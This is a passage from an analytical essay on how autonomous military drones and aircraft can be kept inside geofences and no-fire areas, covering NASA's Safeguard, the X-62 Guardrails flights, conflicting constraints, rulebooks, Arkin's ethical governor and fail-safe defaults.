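Most test cases should be near misses, such as a strike whose effects end ten metres inside a circular zone, a time one minute after the zone takes effect, an approval from the wrong headquarters, or a valid approval for a different mission. Testers can also run the same zone through two companies' programs at thousands of random positions and list every disagreement. This doesn't require knowing the correct answers in advance, but it will miss any mistake that both companies made.

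Another useful test is to delete the entries in the table of fields one at a time and send each incomplete measure to the vehicle. The system should reject the measure and alert the operator. If it silently fills the gap, for example by assuming sea level or treating a blank status as open, it fails the test even if the assumed value is correct.

These tests have to be run on the versions that units have, and again after each change to the software or the manual. A team at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, converted sample messages from the Air Force's planning system into a new format and spent substantial time checking the conversion by hand because no automated tools existed (*C2 Core and UCore Message Design Capstone*, 2009). Testers could now automate most of the comparison, but officers who know what the measure is for would still have to spend time on the answer key.

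## Whether an enforced boundary holds while the vehicle is moving

A vehicle that receives a boundary with its meaning intact must still obey it while moving, and no vehicle can stop or turn instantly. The small monitor that supporters of hard boundaries propose may be useless if it blocks a command two seconds late. NASA engineers and a group of university researchers have flown such monitors on small drones and on a fighter jet. The monitors kept the aircraft from crossing the boundary, though in much easier conditions than in war.

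### What the software does on each pass

Enforcement repeats the same cycle until the vehicle lands:

1. The vehicle estimates its position, speed and heading, usually by combining satellite navigation with inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation.
2. The software tests that position against every stored polygon.
3. It predicts where the vehicle would end up if something had to stop it or turn it now.
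4. If the predicted path comes too close to the edge, the software warns the operator, steers away, lands the vehicle or cuts its motors.

Testing the position against the polygon is the easiest part. The crossing count described earlier works for any closed shape, but a line that passes exactly through a corner can count as one crossing or two. *SAFEGUARD*, by Young, Dill and colleagues, describes a NASA geofence that adds a second test. It traces the boundary once and counts how many times the boundary circles the vehicle, where zero means the vehicle is outside. The engineers checked both methods with mathematical proof software, which exposed awkward shapes that ordinary testing might have missed.

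The check also takes time. Vagal, Markantonakis and Shepherd (2021), in *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, measured about 0.27 seconds for each check on a drone that cost less than $500. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 7.5 metres in that time, before it begins to slow down.

### Safeguard

Most commercial geofences run on the same processor as the autopilot and use the same position data, so a single fault can disable both the geofence and the autopilot. NASA's Langley Research Center built Safeguard, a separate box with its own power and positioning, to remove that weakness. *SAFEGUARD*, the 2016 paper by Dill, Young and Hayhurst that introduced the design, describes two main output lines. One warns the autopilot, which can then change course. The other goes to a separate mechanism that ends the flight, for example by cutting power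 to the motors. Both lines start in a "violation" state and change only when the box has confirmed that the drone is inside its limits, so the drone cannot take off before the box is working.

The operator loads a polygon before the flight, and this is the hard boundary. The terminate boundary lies inside it at a distance ε, the farthest the drone could travel after its motors stop. The warning boundary lies farther in, at ρε, where the operator chooses a number ρ greater than 1. (Around a keep-out zone, both buffers lie outside the polygon.)

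Because ε depends on speed and height, the buffers change size during the flight. Ignoring wind and drag, a drone falling from 30 metres takes √(2 × 30 / 9.81), or about 2.5 seconds, to land. If it was flying level at 5 metres a second, it lands about 12 metres farther on, and at 2 metres a second, about 5 metres.

Young and colleagues sent an eight-rotor drone down a street on the Langley campus at 8 metres a second, straight towards a no-fly zone over a junction. When the box issued its warning, the drone stopped and backed away. It tried to resume its flight plan and backed away twice more, getting closer than the first time because it was flying more slowly. In another flight, they simulated a failed autopilot that ignored the warning, and the box forced a landing before the drone reached the zone.

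Most of these flights ended in a landing rather than a real termination because the engineers wanted to avoid losing their drones. *Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report* (Geuther, Glaab and colleagues, 2020) describes 48 later flights, lasting four hours in total, in preparation for a drone competition. On two of them, the box fired a small explosive cutter that severed the motor cable.

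The first termination is better evidence because it did not go to plan. When the operator switched to automatic flight, the drone surged upwards, then began an emergency descent without holding its position, and the wind carried it towards the boundary. The safety pilot was still trying to regain control when Safeguard cut the power. The drone fell from about 39 metres and came down about 18 metres farther on, still inside the boundary.

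The first drone travelled about 6 metres farther than a simple calculation of its fall would give, and the engineers had set the allowance for such effects too low. Other allowances in the software, such as the one for navigation error, presumably covered the difference. The second drone fell as planned from about 30 metres, drifted 15 metres and landed in a net.

From these two falls, the engineers estimated that each knot of wind carries a drone about 0.57 metres farther during a fall from 30 metres. In the 15-knot wind that the competition would have allowed, that adds 8.6 metres to the 12.4 metres of the simple fall, for a total of 21 metres. Simulations with varied wind and drag gave at most 22.5 metres. The estimate is based on only two falls in light winds, and a heavier drone or a higher flight would need a new estimate.

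The buffer also reduces the area the drone can use. Losing 21 metres on every side of a 100-metre square leaves a 58-metre square, about a third of the original area.

Dill and colleagues accept the loss of the drone because nobody is on board, and they note that Safeguard does nothing to ensure mission success. Their argument depends on keeping the drone over places where a crash would do little harm. It is much weaker for a drone that carries munitions over a town, even if it falls inside its engagement area.

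### Runtime assurance and the safety function

Runtime assurance uses a separate monitor to watch a controller and override it before the vehicle breaks a limit. Few commanders would accept a monitor that destroys an expensive aircraft whenever it nears a line, but there are gentler designs. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes monitors that take over until the aircraft meets set conditions, monitors that fly a prepared manoeuvre and then hand control back, and filters that make small corrections to commands before they reach the aircraft. Cutting the motors is the extreme case because nobody can hand control back afterwards.

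Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that proving an autonomous controller safe by conventional testing could take hundreds of billions of hours, which strengthens the case for proving only the monitor.

To build such a monitor, engineers first write the limit as a safety function *h*. For a straight fence, *h* can be the distance to the fence, positive on the permitted side and negative beyond it. The safe set is every aircraft state where *h* ≥ 0. If the aircraft has several limits, the designer can use the smallest of their safety functions as *h*. This assumes that some manoeuvre can satisfy all the limits at once.

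But an aircraft can be inside the fence and already bound to cross it. A jet one kilometre from the fence, flying straight at it at 200 metres a second, has an *h* of 1,000 metres, well above zero. If it cannot turn within a kilometre, no command from the pilot or the software will keep it inside.

The monitor therefore has to look ahead, and one way to do so is with a backup manoeuvre, such as a hard turn or an emergency stop, that designers choose in advance. On each pass the software simulates this manoeuvre from the aircraft's present state and records the smallest value that *h* takes along the way. It also checks that the manoeuvre ends in a state that the aircraft can hold safely. The result is, in effect, an escape margin, *m*:

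*m* = the smaller of (the lowest *h* during the manoeuvre) and (a score for how safely it ends).

If *m* is zero or more, the aircraft can still escape by flying the backup manoeuvre. The software has already found that path to be safe, so *m* cannot fall below zero while the aircraft follows it. The monitor only has to make sure that the backup is in full control by the time *m* reaches zero.

This guarantee requires the aircraft to be physically capable of the manoeuvre. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024) simulated a different filter that handles other aircraft and fences together, including fences that change with time. They note that the formal guarantee no longer holds if designers just cap the filter's commands at what the aircraft can do. A backup manoeuvre avoids this problem if designers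 build the aircraft's limits into it.

### How much room a jet needs

For a level turn, the radius is

*R* = *V*² / (*g* tan φ),

where *V* is the speed, *g* is gravity at 9.81 metres per second squared and φ is the angle of bank. At 200 metres a second and 60 degrees of bank, *R* is 40,000 / (9.81 × 1.73), or about 2.35 kilometres. An aircraft flying straight at the fence keeps getting closer until it has turned through 90 degrees, by which point it has moved one full radius forward. It therefore has to start turning at least 2.35 kilometres away. If the sensors, the software and the roll into the turn take two seconds, the aircraft travels another 400 metres, which brings the total to about 2.75 kilometres.

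A shallower approach needs much less room. If the aircraft's path meets the fence at 30 degrees, it only has to turn 30 degrees to fly parallel to the fence, and it moves *R*(1 − cos 30°), or about 315 metres, closer during the turn. The two-second delay adds 200 metres. A fixed buffer sized for the worst case would keep this aircraft more than two kilometres farther from the fence than necessary.

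Banking harder also reduces the turn radius, to about 1.1 kilometres at 75 degrees, but the wings must then produce lift of nearly four times the aircraft's weight, compared with twice its weight at 60 degrees. Speed matters more because the radius grows with the square of the speed, so halving the speed cuts the radius to a quarter.

These distances limit how small an engagement box can usefully be. At 200 metres a second and 60 degrees of bank, the jet turns in a circle 4.7 kilometres across, so it cannot circle inside the two-kilometre square used earlier to count civilian vehicles. A small winged drone flying at 28 metres a second and the same bank turns in a circle 92 metres across and could use almost the whole box. A commander who wants a small box therefore has to choose a slow vehicle, or send a fast one through with its weapons enabled only while it is inside.

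### The Guardrails flights

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues have tested this method on a full-sized aircraft. In September 2024, at Edwards Air Force Base in California, they flew a filter called Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter that the US Air Force uses to try out flight software. Their paper *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, published in March 2026, reports that the system completed all 14 test points over five flights, including several in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits.

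The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn in whichever direction was shorter. Guardrails does not switch abruptly to the turn. It blends the turn with the pilot's commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−β · max(0, *m*)).

Far from the fence, *m* is large, λ is close to zero, and the pilot flies normally. At *m* = 0, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. The constant β determines how close to the limit the change happens. If the pilot commands a roll towards the fence at 40 degrees a second and the backup commands 10 degrees a second the other way, the aircraft still rolls towards the fence at 15 degrees a second when λ = 0.5, but rolls away at 5 degrees a second when λ = 0.9.

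The team tested one limit at a time and then combined them:

- **Altitude.** The pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then to descend through a floor of 18,700 feet. The aircraft stayed between them, and the pilot always kept some control.
- **Geofence.** The pilot flew directly at the fence. Guardrails banked the jet until it was flying parallel to the line, and for about 25 seconds the pilot tried to roll back towards it without success.
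- **Geofence, floor and load factor together.** Load factor is the force that the pilot feels, in multiples of gravity. Guardrails banked the jet to 75 degrees to keep it inside the fence. The pilot then turned away, came back for a second attempt with the nose down, and pulled up hard at the floor. Guardrails allowed the pull-up but limited the commanded load to 4 g.

In the longest test, the pilot spent ten minutes trying to break all three limits, and the aircraft stayed inside the fence and above the floor.

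Measured loads exceeded the load-factor limit by fractions of a g, because Guardrails limited the command instead of the load, and the real aircraft responded in a more complicated way than its model predicted. This is a minor fault for a load limit, but the same kind of error in a position limit would put the aircraft across the boundary, so designers would need to add a margin.

The jet also bobbed near the altitude limits as control passed back and forth between the pilot and the backup. A filter that took control more firmly would reduce the bobbing, but the team preferred to leave the pilot more authority. Near the floor, Guardrails intervened earlier than necessary.

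The tests were easier than enforcing a military boundary would be, partly because the fence was a single straight line. In a closed box, turning away from one side can carry the aircraft into the next, and near a corner there may be no safe turn.

The model of the aircraft also ignored wind. At 200 metres a second and 60 degrees of bank, a 90-degree turn takes about 18 seconds, during which a 20-metre-a-second wind blowing towards the fence would push the aircraft about 370 metres closer. The filter constantly repeats its prediction, so it would detect that the aircraft was getting too close, but it could correct the error only if the aircraft could still bank more steeply.

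A human pilot flew every test, although an AI system can also fly the X-62. The mathematics does not depend on who gives the commands, so a determined pilot is a reasonable stand-in for a faulty program. But a program may combine commands in ways that no pilot would, which could expose differences between the simple model and the real aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues write that the X-62 has its own safety trips, which switch off an experimental controller, and room for a safety pilot who can take over. An uncrewed vehicle would have no safety pilot on board.

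Fourteen successes out of fourteen are also weak evidence about rare failures. Even if the tests had been independent trials, the true failure rate could be almost one in five at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The case for Guardrails therefore rests mainly on the proof, and the flights show that the proof's assumptions were close enough to reality on those days.

| | Safeguard | Guardrails |
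|---|---|---|
| Response near the boundary | Warns the autopilot, then ends the flight | Blends in a turn and returns control afterwards |
| Source of position data | Its own receivers | The aircraft's own systems |
| What it has to predict | How far the drone falls or drifts | The whole escape manoeuvre |
| Effect of a false alarm | A landed or wrecked drone | A few seconds of unwanted turning |
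| Main flight evidence | Small drones at up to about 8 metres a second | A crewed fighter at a straight fence |

Safeguard continues to work if the autopilot fails completely, but Guardrails can save the aircraft only if the aircraft's data and controls still work. An armed force could fit both, using a filter for ordinary approaches and a separate box for cases the filter misses. Ancel et al. (2024) tested a related arrangement on small NASA drones, with software that runs separately from the autopilot, assesses risk during flight, and can start an emergency response itself or leave it to the pilot.

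### A drone at 100 kilometres an hour

An earlier version of the filter had worked on a much smaller aircraft. In *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones* (Singletary, Swann and colleagues, 2022), a pilot flew a racing drone at 104 kilometres an hour towards a virtual wall. The drone began to brake 15 metres away and stopped 1.7 metres short, while the pilot was still trying to push through. It decelerated at more than 3 g on average, tilting almost 90 degrees to do so. The backup manoeuvre was to stop and, if the drone was very close to the wall, to back away.

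In another test, the pilot stopped sending commands when the drone was at a height of 70 metres, to imitate a lost radio link. The drone fell, reaching about 60 kilometres an hour, and the filter stopped it 1.8 metres above the ground. The result supports the claim that a boundary stored on board can work without a data link.

The filter ran 400 times a second on a 10-gram computer, taking about 0.35 milliseconds each time. Computing time and weight are therefore not serious obstacles to putting such a monitor on a small drone. The box-shaped fence was more realistic than the straight line used for the jet, but the drone could stop in mid-air, which a winged aircraft cannot do.

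### Errors in position

A monitor enforces the boundary using the vehicle's estimated position. If that estimate is off by 30 metres, the vehicle can be 30 metres outside the boundary while its own log shows no violation, so testers need to measure its position independently.

The usual proofs that a boundary holds assume that the software knows the vehicle's exact position and speed. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) removes that assumption. Its method surrounds the predicted escape path with an envelope containing every path the vehicle might actually follow, and requires the whole envelope to stay inside the boundary. It also allows for the backup manoeuvre relying on the same imperfect estimate of position and speed. The paper tests the method only in simulation, and the method requires a known upper limit on the measurement error.

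Enemy interference with satellite navigation can leave that requirement unmet. If the signal disappears, the vehicle can at least detect the loss. A plausible false position is more dangerous because the monitor may keep enforcing the boundary in the wrong place.

Safeguard ends the flight if either of its two position sources fails or if they disagree too much. That protects people outside the boundary, but in a war where interference is routine, a force could lose many of its drones this way. Comparing the sources also doesn't help if both are wrong in the same way. Young and colleagues warn that satellite systems share many causes of failure. For their tests, they paired satellite positioning with a local network of ground transmitters, which a force advancing into enemy territory would not normally have.

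A less drastic response is to continue on inertial sensors for a limited time. Suppose a drone is 200 metres inside its boundary when it loses satellite navigation, needs 20 metres to stop, and has a position error of 5 metres that grows by 1 metre every second. The envelope reaches the boundary after 200 − 20 − 5 = 175 seconds, so the drone must turn back or land before then. The designer needs a realistic estimate of how fast the error grows, because an underestimate could let the drone cross the boundary.

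Uncertainty about the vehicle itself calls for similar allowances. *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2025) adds a margin for the gap between the predicted and actual escape paths when an unknown force, such as wind, acts on the vehicle. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) extends the guarantee to vehicles whose characteristics the designer knows only within a range. Battle damage could take a vehicle outside any range its designer thought reasonable.

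### What remains untested

None of these flights tested a filter keeping a full-sized aircraft inside a closed boundary while a learned controller flew it. The Guardrails team also did not fly with a fence that moved or appeared during the flight, although commanders often change control measures. The jet in the example could not turn in time to avoid a new zone that appeared two kilometres ahead. The tests all used aircraft, so they provide little evidence about a ground vehicle braking on mud or a boat in a strong current.

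The most informative next test would probably combine these difficulties by flying a learned controller inside a boundary with corners, in a known wind and with degraded position data. It would need hundreds of approaches to the boundary instead of 14 test points, and an independent tracking system to record how often and how far the aircraft crossed it.

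## What gives way when constraints conflict with each other or with the mission

The jet always had somewhere safe to turn in the Guardrails flights, but a drone in a war may not. Several commanders draw its boundaries, at different times and for different reasons, and the staff who remove conflicts between those boundaries consider planned traffic, not one vehicle that is off its route and low on fuel. A limit can also conflict with the mission when the best target or the shortest route lies beyond it. That conflict is easier to resolve, unless engineers encode the limit as a penalty that can be traded against the mission's value.

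### When a valuable target can buy a violation

Suppose planning software scores each possible strike by the value of what it would destroy, and subtracts 1,000 points if the weapon's effects would reach into a no-fire area. A truck is worth 50 points, a rocket launcher 400 and a headquarters 1,200. The penalty protects the area from strikes on single trucks and launchers, so the software will probably pass a test that uses only those targets. But a strike on the headquarters still scores 200 and goes ahead, as does one that would destroy three launchers parked together.

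A larger penalty does not solve the problem. If engineers raise it to a million points and multiply it by the chance that the effects reach the area, a 1 in 1,000 chance subtracts 1,000 points, and the headquarters is still worth attacking. A 1 in 10,000 chance subtracts only 100 points, but that is enough to rule out the truck. The software therefore applies a different level of acceptable risk to each target, and these levels change whenever the staff revalue their targets. No commander has approved any of them. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in self-driving cars, where the right weights depend heavily on the scenario and engineers easily misread them.

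A hard constraint avoids this, because the planner discards every such strike before it compares values.

Hard constraints on firing can always be satisfied together, because holding fire complies with every no-fire area, every entry on the no-strike list and every restriction in the rules of engagement. The usual objection to hard constraints, that they can leave the software with no solution, therefore doesn't apply to the decision to fire. Holding fire may leave friendly troops without support, but that is a conflict with the mission, not between constraints. Constraints on movement can leave an aircraft with no solution, because it has to be somewhere and most winged aircraft cannot stop. The case for hard constraints is therefore much stronger for releasing weapons than for moving the vehicle.

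### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, used this property in a design he called the ethical governor. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon, and it permits the attack only if

no prohibition applies **and** at least one obligation applies.

Prohibitions come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Obligations come from the orders for the particular mission, such as an order to attack enemy convoys in a named kill zone. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) explain in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that an attack must be obligatory, not merely permissible, because this makes it clearer who is responsible. Before each mission, the operator must read and accept each obligation separately. A programmer who followed this design could not mistake a kill box for permission to attack, since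 being inside the box would satisfy only one of several conditions.

Arkin's team tested the governor only in simulation. In one scenario, based on a 2006 incident in which American forces declined to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral, a drone finds fighters gathered in a cemetery inside its kill zone. An obligation to attack applies, but so does a prohibition on attacking cultural property, and the governor blocks the attack. In another, a convoy stops between a hospital, an apartment block and a taxi. The software searches weapons and aiming points until it finds a strike that damages neither building. The people in the taxi may still die, because the team had allowed limited civilian harm for a target of that importance. The governor combines hard prohibitions with a limit on other harm that rises with the target's importance. Its decisions depend on the drone correctly identifying the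 fighters and the taxi, which the team assumed would become possible.

Arkin and colleagues would let people override the governor, but make it much easier to stop an attack than to permit one. One operator can stop an attack immediately. Permitting an attack that the governor has blocked takes coded authorisation from two people, ideally the operator and the operator's immediate superior, who must first read an explanation of each rule they are about to break. The two people then accept full responsibility, and the robot becomes an extension of them. The system reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues also suggest that it may be wiser to leave out the option to permit blocked attacks, so that the machine can only err by not firing.

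That advice fits prohibitions from the laws of war better than it fits control measures, most of which provide for approvals.

The design also has a flaw in combining the two signals with an "exclusive or", which reverses the governor's decision whenever the override is on. Suppose an operator uses the override to stop an attack that the governor had allowed. A bus then pulls up beside the target, and the governor withdraws its permission. If the override is still on, it reverses that refusal, and the weapon can fire. Separate "stop" and "permit" signals, with "stop" always taking priority, would avoid this.

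Soldiers may excuse civilian deaths as self-defence, but Arkin and colleagues argue that a robot needs no such excuse and should value civilian lives above its own survival. They would still allow it to defend soldiers under attack. The exception that permits fire into a no-fire area for immediate protection should therefore cover a drone helping a trapped platoon, on the platoon commander's judgement, but not a drone saving only itself. It is less clear whether a drone may fire to save itself when troops depend on it, for instance as their only protection on a road.

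### Limits that exclude each other

Prohibitions on movement can conflict, and a monitor that combines them by taking the minimum of their safety functions, *h* = min(*h*₁, *h*₂, …, *h*ₙ), may then find no safe action.

Suppose a drone flying up a valley must stay at least 30 metres from the hillside and out of a no-fly area that begins 100 metres from it. If *x* is the drone's distance from the hillside, the constraints are *h*₁ = *x* − 30 ≥ 0 and *h*₂ = 100 − *x* ≥ 0, and any distance between 30 and 100 metres satisfies both. If the no-fly area then expands to within 10 metres of the hillside, *h*₂ becomes 10 − *x* and no distance satisfies both constraints. The highest value that the smaller of *h*₁ and *h*₂ can reach is −10, at *x* = 20, where the drone is 10 metres too close to the hillside and 10 metres inside the no-fly area.

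A pilot would probably stay 30 metres from the rock, fly 20 metres into the no-fly area and report it. The minimum cannot express that preference because it treats a metre of one limit the same as a metre of any other. If one limit is a distance and another is the load on the wings, the designer also has to choose a scale to compare them, which amounts to choosing a weight.

Molnar and colleagues replace the minimum with a smooth formula that is easier for a controller to use. It never exceeds the true minimum but can fall below it by up to ln(*n*)/κ, where *n* is the number of limits and κ is a constant the designer sets. In their simulation of one other aircraft and two fences, κ was 0.007, so the filter could be too cautious by up to 157 metres. They warn that the method works only if the limits do not contradict each other, and that the general conditions for this are still an open problem.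 One of their simpler filters also steered a simulated aircraft towards a fence and then commanded it to stop in mid-air, which satisfied the limit but was impossible for that type of aircraft.

The best figures on how often limits conflict come from a simulated warehouse in *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (Wu, Ghoreishi and colleagues, 2026). The paper's filter works out each robot's limits from a formal description of the robot and its load, and sets each limit so that the robot could always obey it in isolation. Even so, robots broke a limit in 20 to 70 per cent of episodes, depending on the scenario, and every violation followed a conflict between limits. The worst intrusion was typically 10 to 17 per cent of the required distance. The simulated people ignored the robots, which made conflicts more likely than in a real warehouse, though people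 in a war may not make way for a drone either. Wu and colleagues also proved that three robots can all keep safe braking distances from one another and still be in a position where a collision is unavoidable.

When their filter finds no command that satisfies every limit, it minimises the sum of the squared violations, with the same weight for each. To see the effect, suppose one limit requires a robot to accelerate to the right at 1 metre per second squared or more, and another requires the same to the left. Leaving aside the robot's own intended command, the filter minimises

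(1 − *u*)² + (1 + *u*)²,

which is smallest at *u* = 0. The robot does neither and breaks both limits equally, even if one protects a person and the other an empty floor.

*Decentralized CBF-based Safety Filters for Collision Avoidance of Cooperative Missile Systems* (2025) proposes larger weights for the more critical limits. With a weight of 9 on the first term, the solution becomes *u* = 0.8, which breaks the first limit by 0.2 and the second by 1.8. This is an improvement, but the weighting still lets the optimizer violate the major limit to reduce a large enough violation of the minor one.

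Some conflicts exist only in the software. A cautious filter may find no solution when harder braking would work, and engineers can fix that by retuning it. *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) recommends first checking whether the vehicle can physically satisfy the limits. In its example of a vehicle moving between two walls, retuning the filter can restore a permitted command, but beyond a certain speed even full braking comes too late.

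Preventing a conflict is better than resolving it afterward. The warehouse software does not let a robot pick up a hazardous load until the robot is far enough from people to meet the load's stricter limits. Similarly, before a new zone takes effect, a command post could list the vehicles that the zone would trap and move them first. It could not do this for an emergency zone that has to start immediately, or for a vehicle that has lost its link.

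### Ranking the limits

Engineers can also rank the limits instead of weighting them. Under a strict ranking, the software compares two routes on the most important rule and considers the next rule only if they tie. Minimum-violation planning uses such a ranking when a vehicle cannot obey every rule. It scores how badly each route breaks each rule and picks the route whose violations are smallest in order of priority. In an example by Halder and colleagues, a car has five possible routes past a broken-down vehicle. The planner ranks the route that ends in a collision last, and prefers a route that leaves the lane and returns to it over similar routes that never return.

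A limit ranked above the mission works exactly like a hard constraint as long as the vehicle can obey it, because no gain on a lower-ranked goal can make up for breaking it. When the vehicle cannot obey the limit, a planner that uses the ranking can still choose a plan, whereas one that uses a hard constraint has no valid plan to choose.

Weights can imitate a strict ranking only under special conditions. If each of three rules is simply kept or broken, weights of 4, 2 and 1 work, because breaking both lower rules costs 3. They fail when violations come in degrees, since breaking the second rule three times as badly costs 6. Halder and colleagues get round this by rounding each violation to a few steps and packing the steps into a single number, much as digits make up a larger number. With four steps per rule, from 0 to 3, the score is

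16*a* + 4*b* + *c*.

The worst possible violation of the two lower rules carries a penalty of 15, which is less than the penalty for the smallest violation of the top rule. This method loses some precision because it treats violations that round to the same step as equal.

A strict ranking can also be too strict. Suppose one route has a 1 in 10,000 chance of entering a no-fly area and takes an hour, while another has a 1 in 5,000 chance and takes 40 minutes. A strict ranking always chooses the first, however small the difference in risk and however urgent the mission. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, gives each rule a threshold, γ, and counts only the risk *q* above it:

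excess = max(0, *q* − γ).

If the commander accepts a chance of 1 in 1,000, neither route has excess risk, and the software chooses the faster one under a lower-ranked rule. Wongpiromsarn tested the method on a simulated car merging onto a motorway, ranking collision avoidance above keeping a three-second gap. Commanders would have to state the acceptable risk openly, which nobody had to do with the million-point penalty. The comparison still depends on the software estimating the risks correctly.

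### Rulebooks

A complete ranking requires someone to compare every pair of rules, including pairs that nobody has thought about. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes an alternative developed for nuTonomy, a self-driving car company. Each rule is a score that is zero when the car obeys and grows as the violation gets worse. In a rulebook, one rule may rank above another, two may rank equally, or two may have no ranking relative to each other. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule.

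A car may be able to pass an obstacle either by squeezing past inside its lane or by crossing the lane boundary to leave more room. If the rulebook does not rank "stay in lane" against "keep your distance", either choice is acceptable. Stopping behind the obstacle is not, because "do not get blocked" ranks above both. Penalty weights and strict rankings are both special cases of a rulebook. According to *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026), weighting amounts to giving all the rules equal rank, and a strict ranking orders every pair of rules.

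The scheme never treats a problem as impossible. Censi and colleagues write that when every outcome is terrible, the machine must still choose the least catastrophic one. That choice depends on how engineers score violations. If a no-fly rule scores 0 outside the area and 1 inside it, the score gives a drone that has already entered no incentive to leave quickly. If the score is the time spent inside multiplied by the depth of the intrusion, the drone will take the shortest way out.

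Staff can refine a rulebook by ranking pairs of rules that it left unranked, and Wongpiromsarn notes that the best choice under the refined version is also a best choice under the original. Adding a rule is riskier because, as Censi and colleagues show, it is certain to preserve earlier preferences only if it ranks below all the others. A no-fire area that appears during a mission belongs near the top, so it can reverse choices that the staff have already tested.

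Priorities may also need to change with the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of test scenarios for self-driving cars, sorts rules into groups such as safety, road compliance and passenger comfort, and reorders whole groups when, for example, an emergency vehicle is near. Grouping leaves fewer pairs to rank, since twelve kinds of control measure make 66 pairs and four groups make 6.

### A blocked way home

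Suppose a fixed-wing surveillance drone loses its link with enough fuel left to fly 40 kilometres. Its base is 30 kilometres away in a straight line, but 6 kilometres of that route cross a no-fly area that has just become active, at a start time already stored on board. The way round is 46 kilometres, so the drone would come down 6 kilometres short of the base, near a village. Planners have marked an empty marsh 8 kilometres away as a place to ditch.

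If "stay out of the area", "do not come down near people" and "bring the drone home" are all hard constraints, the problem has no solution. A planner that scores violations has three options to compare:

| Option | Danger to people on the ground | Kilometres inside the area | Drones lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly straight home | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Take the detour | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ditch in the marsh | 0 | 0 | 1 |

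If the rules rank protecting people first, respecting the area boundary second and saving the drone third, the drone ditches in the marsh. If the last two are swapped, it flies straight home. Both rankings rule out the detour, which a drone with a rigid fence and a simple "return to base" instruction would attempt. Ranking people first and leaving the other two rules unranked would also rule out the detour, but whoever completes the ranking would then decide between the marsh and the direct route.

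Which ranking is better depends on why the area exists. If it keeps the air clear for rocket fire, crossing it mainly endangers the drone itself, for less than four minutes, and ditching would certainly destroy the drone to avoid a small chance of losing it. If helicopters full of soldiers are waiting there, crossing endangers people. The crossing should then be scored under the first rule, and both rankings lead to ditching in the marsh. The distance flown inside the area is a poor measure of either danger. If the order stated the area's purpose, engineers could score what the area protects.

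The ranking also determines how long the drone can wait for the link to return. If it does, a controller might clear the drone through the area. The drone can circle for six minutes, or 10 kilometres, before the base is out of reach even on the direct route, while the marsh stays within reach for about 19 minutes. The drone can therefore wait nearly 19 minutes if staying out of the area ranks above saving the drone, but only six if the order is reversed.

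### Default actions

Designers usually prepare for a lost link or an unsolvable conflict with a default action. The common ones are to return, loiter, land or end the flight, and each can fail:

| Default | What it needs | How it can make things worse |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Fuel, a known position and an open route | An enemy who jams the link can follow the drone home or wait along its path |
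| Loiter | Fuel and clear airspace | It uses up the fuel that other options need |
| Land | Suitable ground nearby | The enemy may capture the vehicle |
| End the flight | A mechanism that still works | The vehicle falls on whatever is below |

Stopping can be unsafe. A ground vehicle that stops on a narrow road can block a convoy or an ambulance, and a boat that stops will drift, possibly across the boundary it stopped to avoid.

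Because any fallback can be unavailable, designers need a sequence of them with deadlines, such as circling for six minutes, then flying home, or ditching if the route home is still closed. The last step has to be one that always works, such as cutting the motors, which NASA's Safeguard system does.

A weapon that has left its aircraft cannot hold fire, return or wait for long, so its default has to be a place. The US Air Force saw such a default in use on the first flight test of Golden Horde, a programme to make weapons that cooperate after release. The Air Force Research Laboratory, or AFRL, reported that on 15 December an F-16 dropped two modified Small Diameter Bombs, and The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force F-16 Released Collaborative Small Diameter Bombs* (2021) confirms that the year was 2020. The test went as follows:

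1. The bombs made contact with each other, and their seekers detected a GPS jammer.
2. They checked the jammer against "rules of engagement", in this case constraints that a mission planner had loaded beforehand, and found that it was not the highest-priority target.
3. They worked out together which two targets had the highest priority.
4. Because someone had loaded the wrong software, the new guidance commands never reached the bombs' navigation systems.
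5. Without updated target locations, the bombs hit a "fail-safe target location".

Air & Space Forces Magazine gave the same account. The test is commonly described as one in which weapons without target data went to a preset point. That description is therefore accurate, although the bombs had selected targets and only failed to act on the selection. The default apparently worked because it did not depend on the part of the software that had failed.

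This is only one drop, meant to show cooperation between the bombs. Both bombs ended up at the default after the same mistake. AFRL said it understood the cause. AFRL (2021) reported success with four bombs in a second test on 19 February 2021.

A fail-safe point is also a place where a bomb explodes. Planners can keep it empty on a test range, but in a war civilians could be there by the time the bomb arrives, so planners would have to choose it as carefully as a target, and probably under the same legal duties.

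### Who sets the order

NASA and the University of Tulsa built software for uncrewed aircraft with separate monitors for hitting the ground, hitting other aircraft and crossing a geofence. When several monitors trigger at once, a component the team named the "moral compass" gives control to the one whose hazard has the worst consequence. Mark Skoog, the project's lead at NASA, said in Aviation Week's podcast *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021) that the regulator, or whoever has authority where the aircraft flies, supplies the weightings for how bad each consequence is. These could differ between open country and a city.

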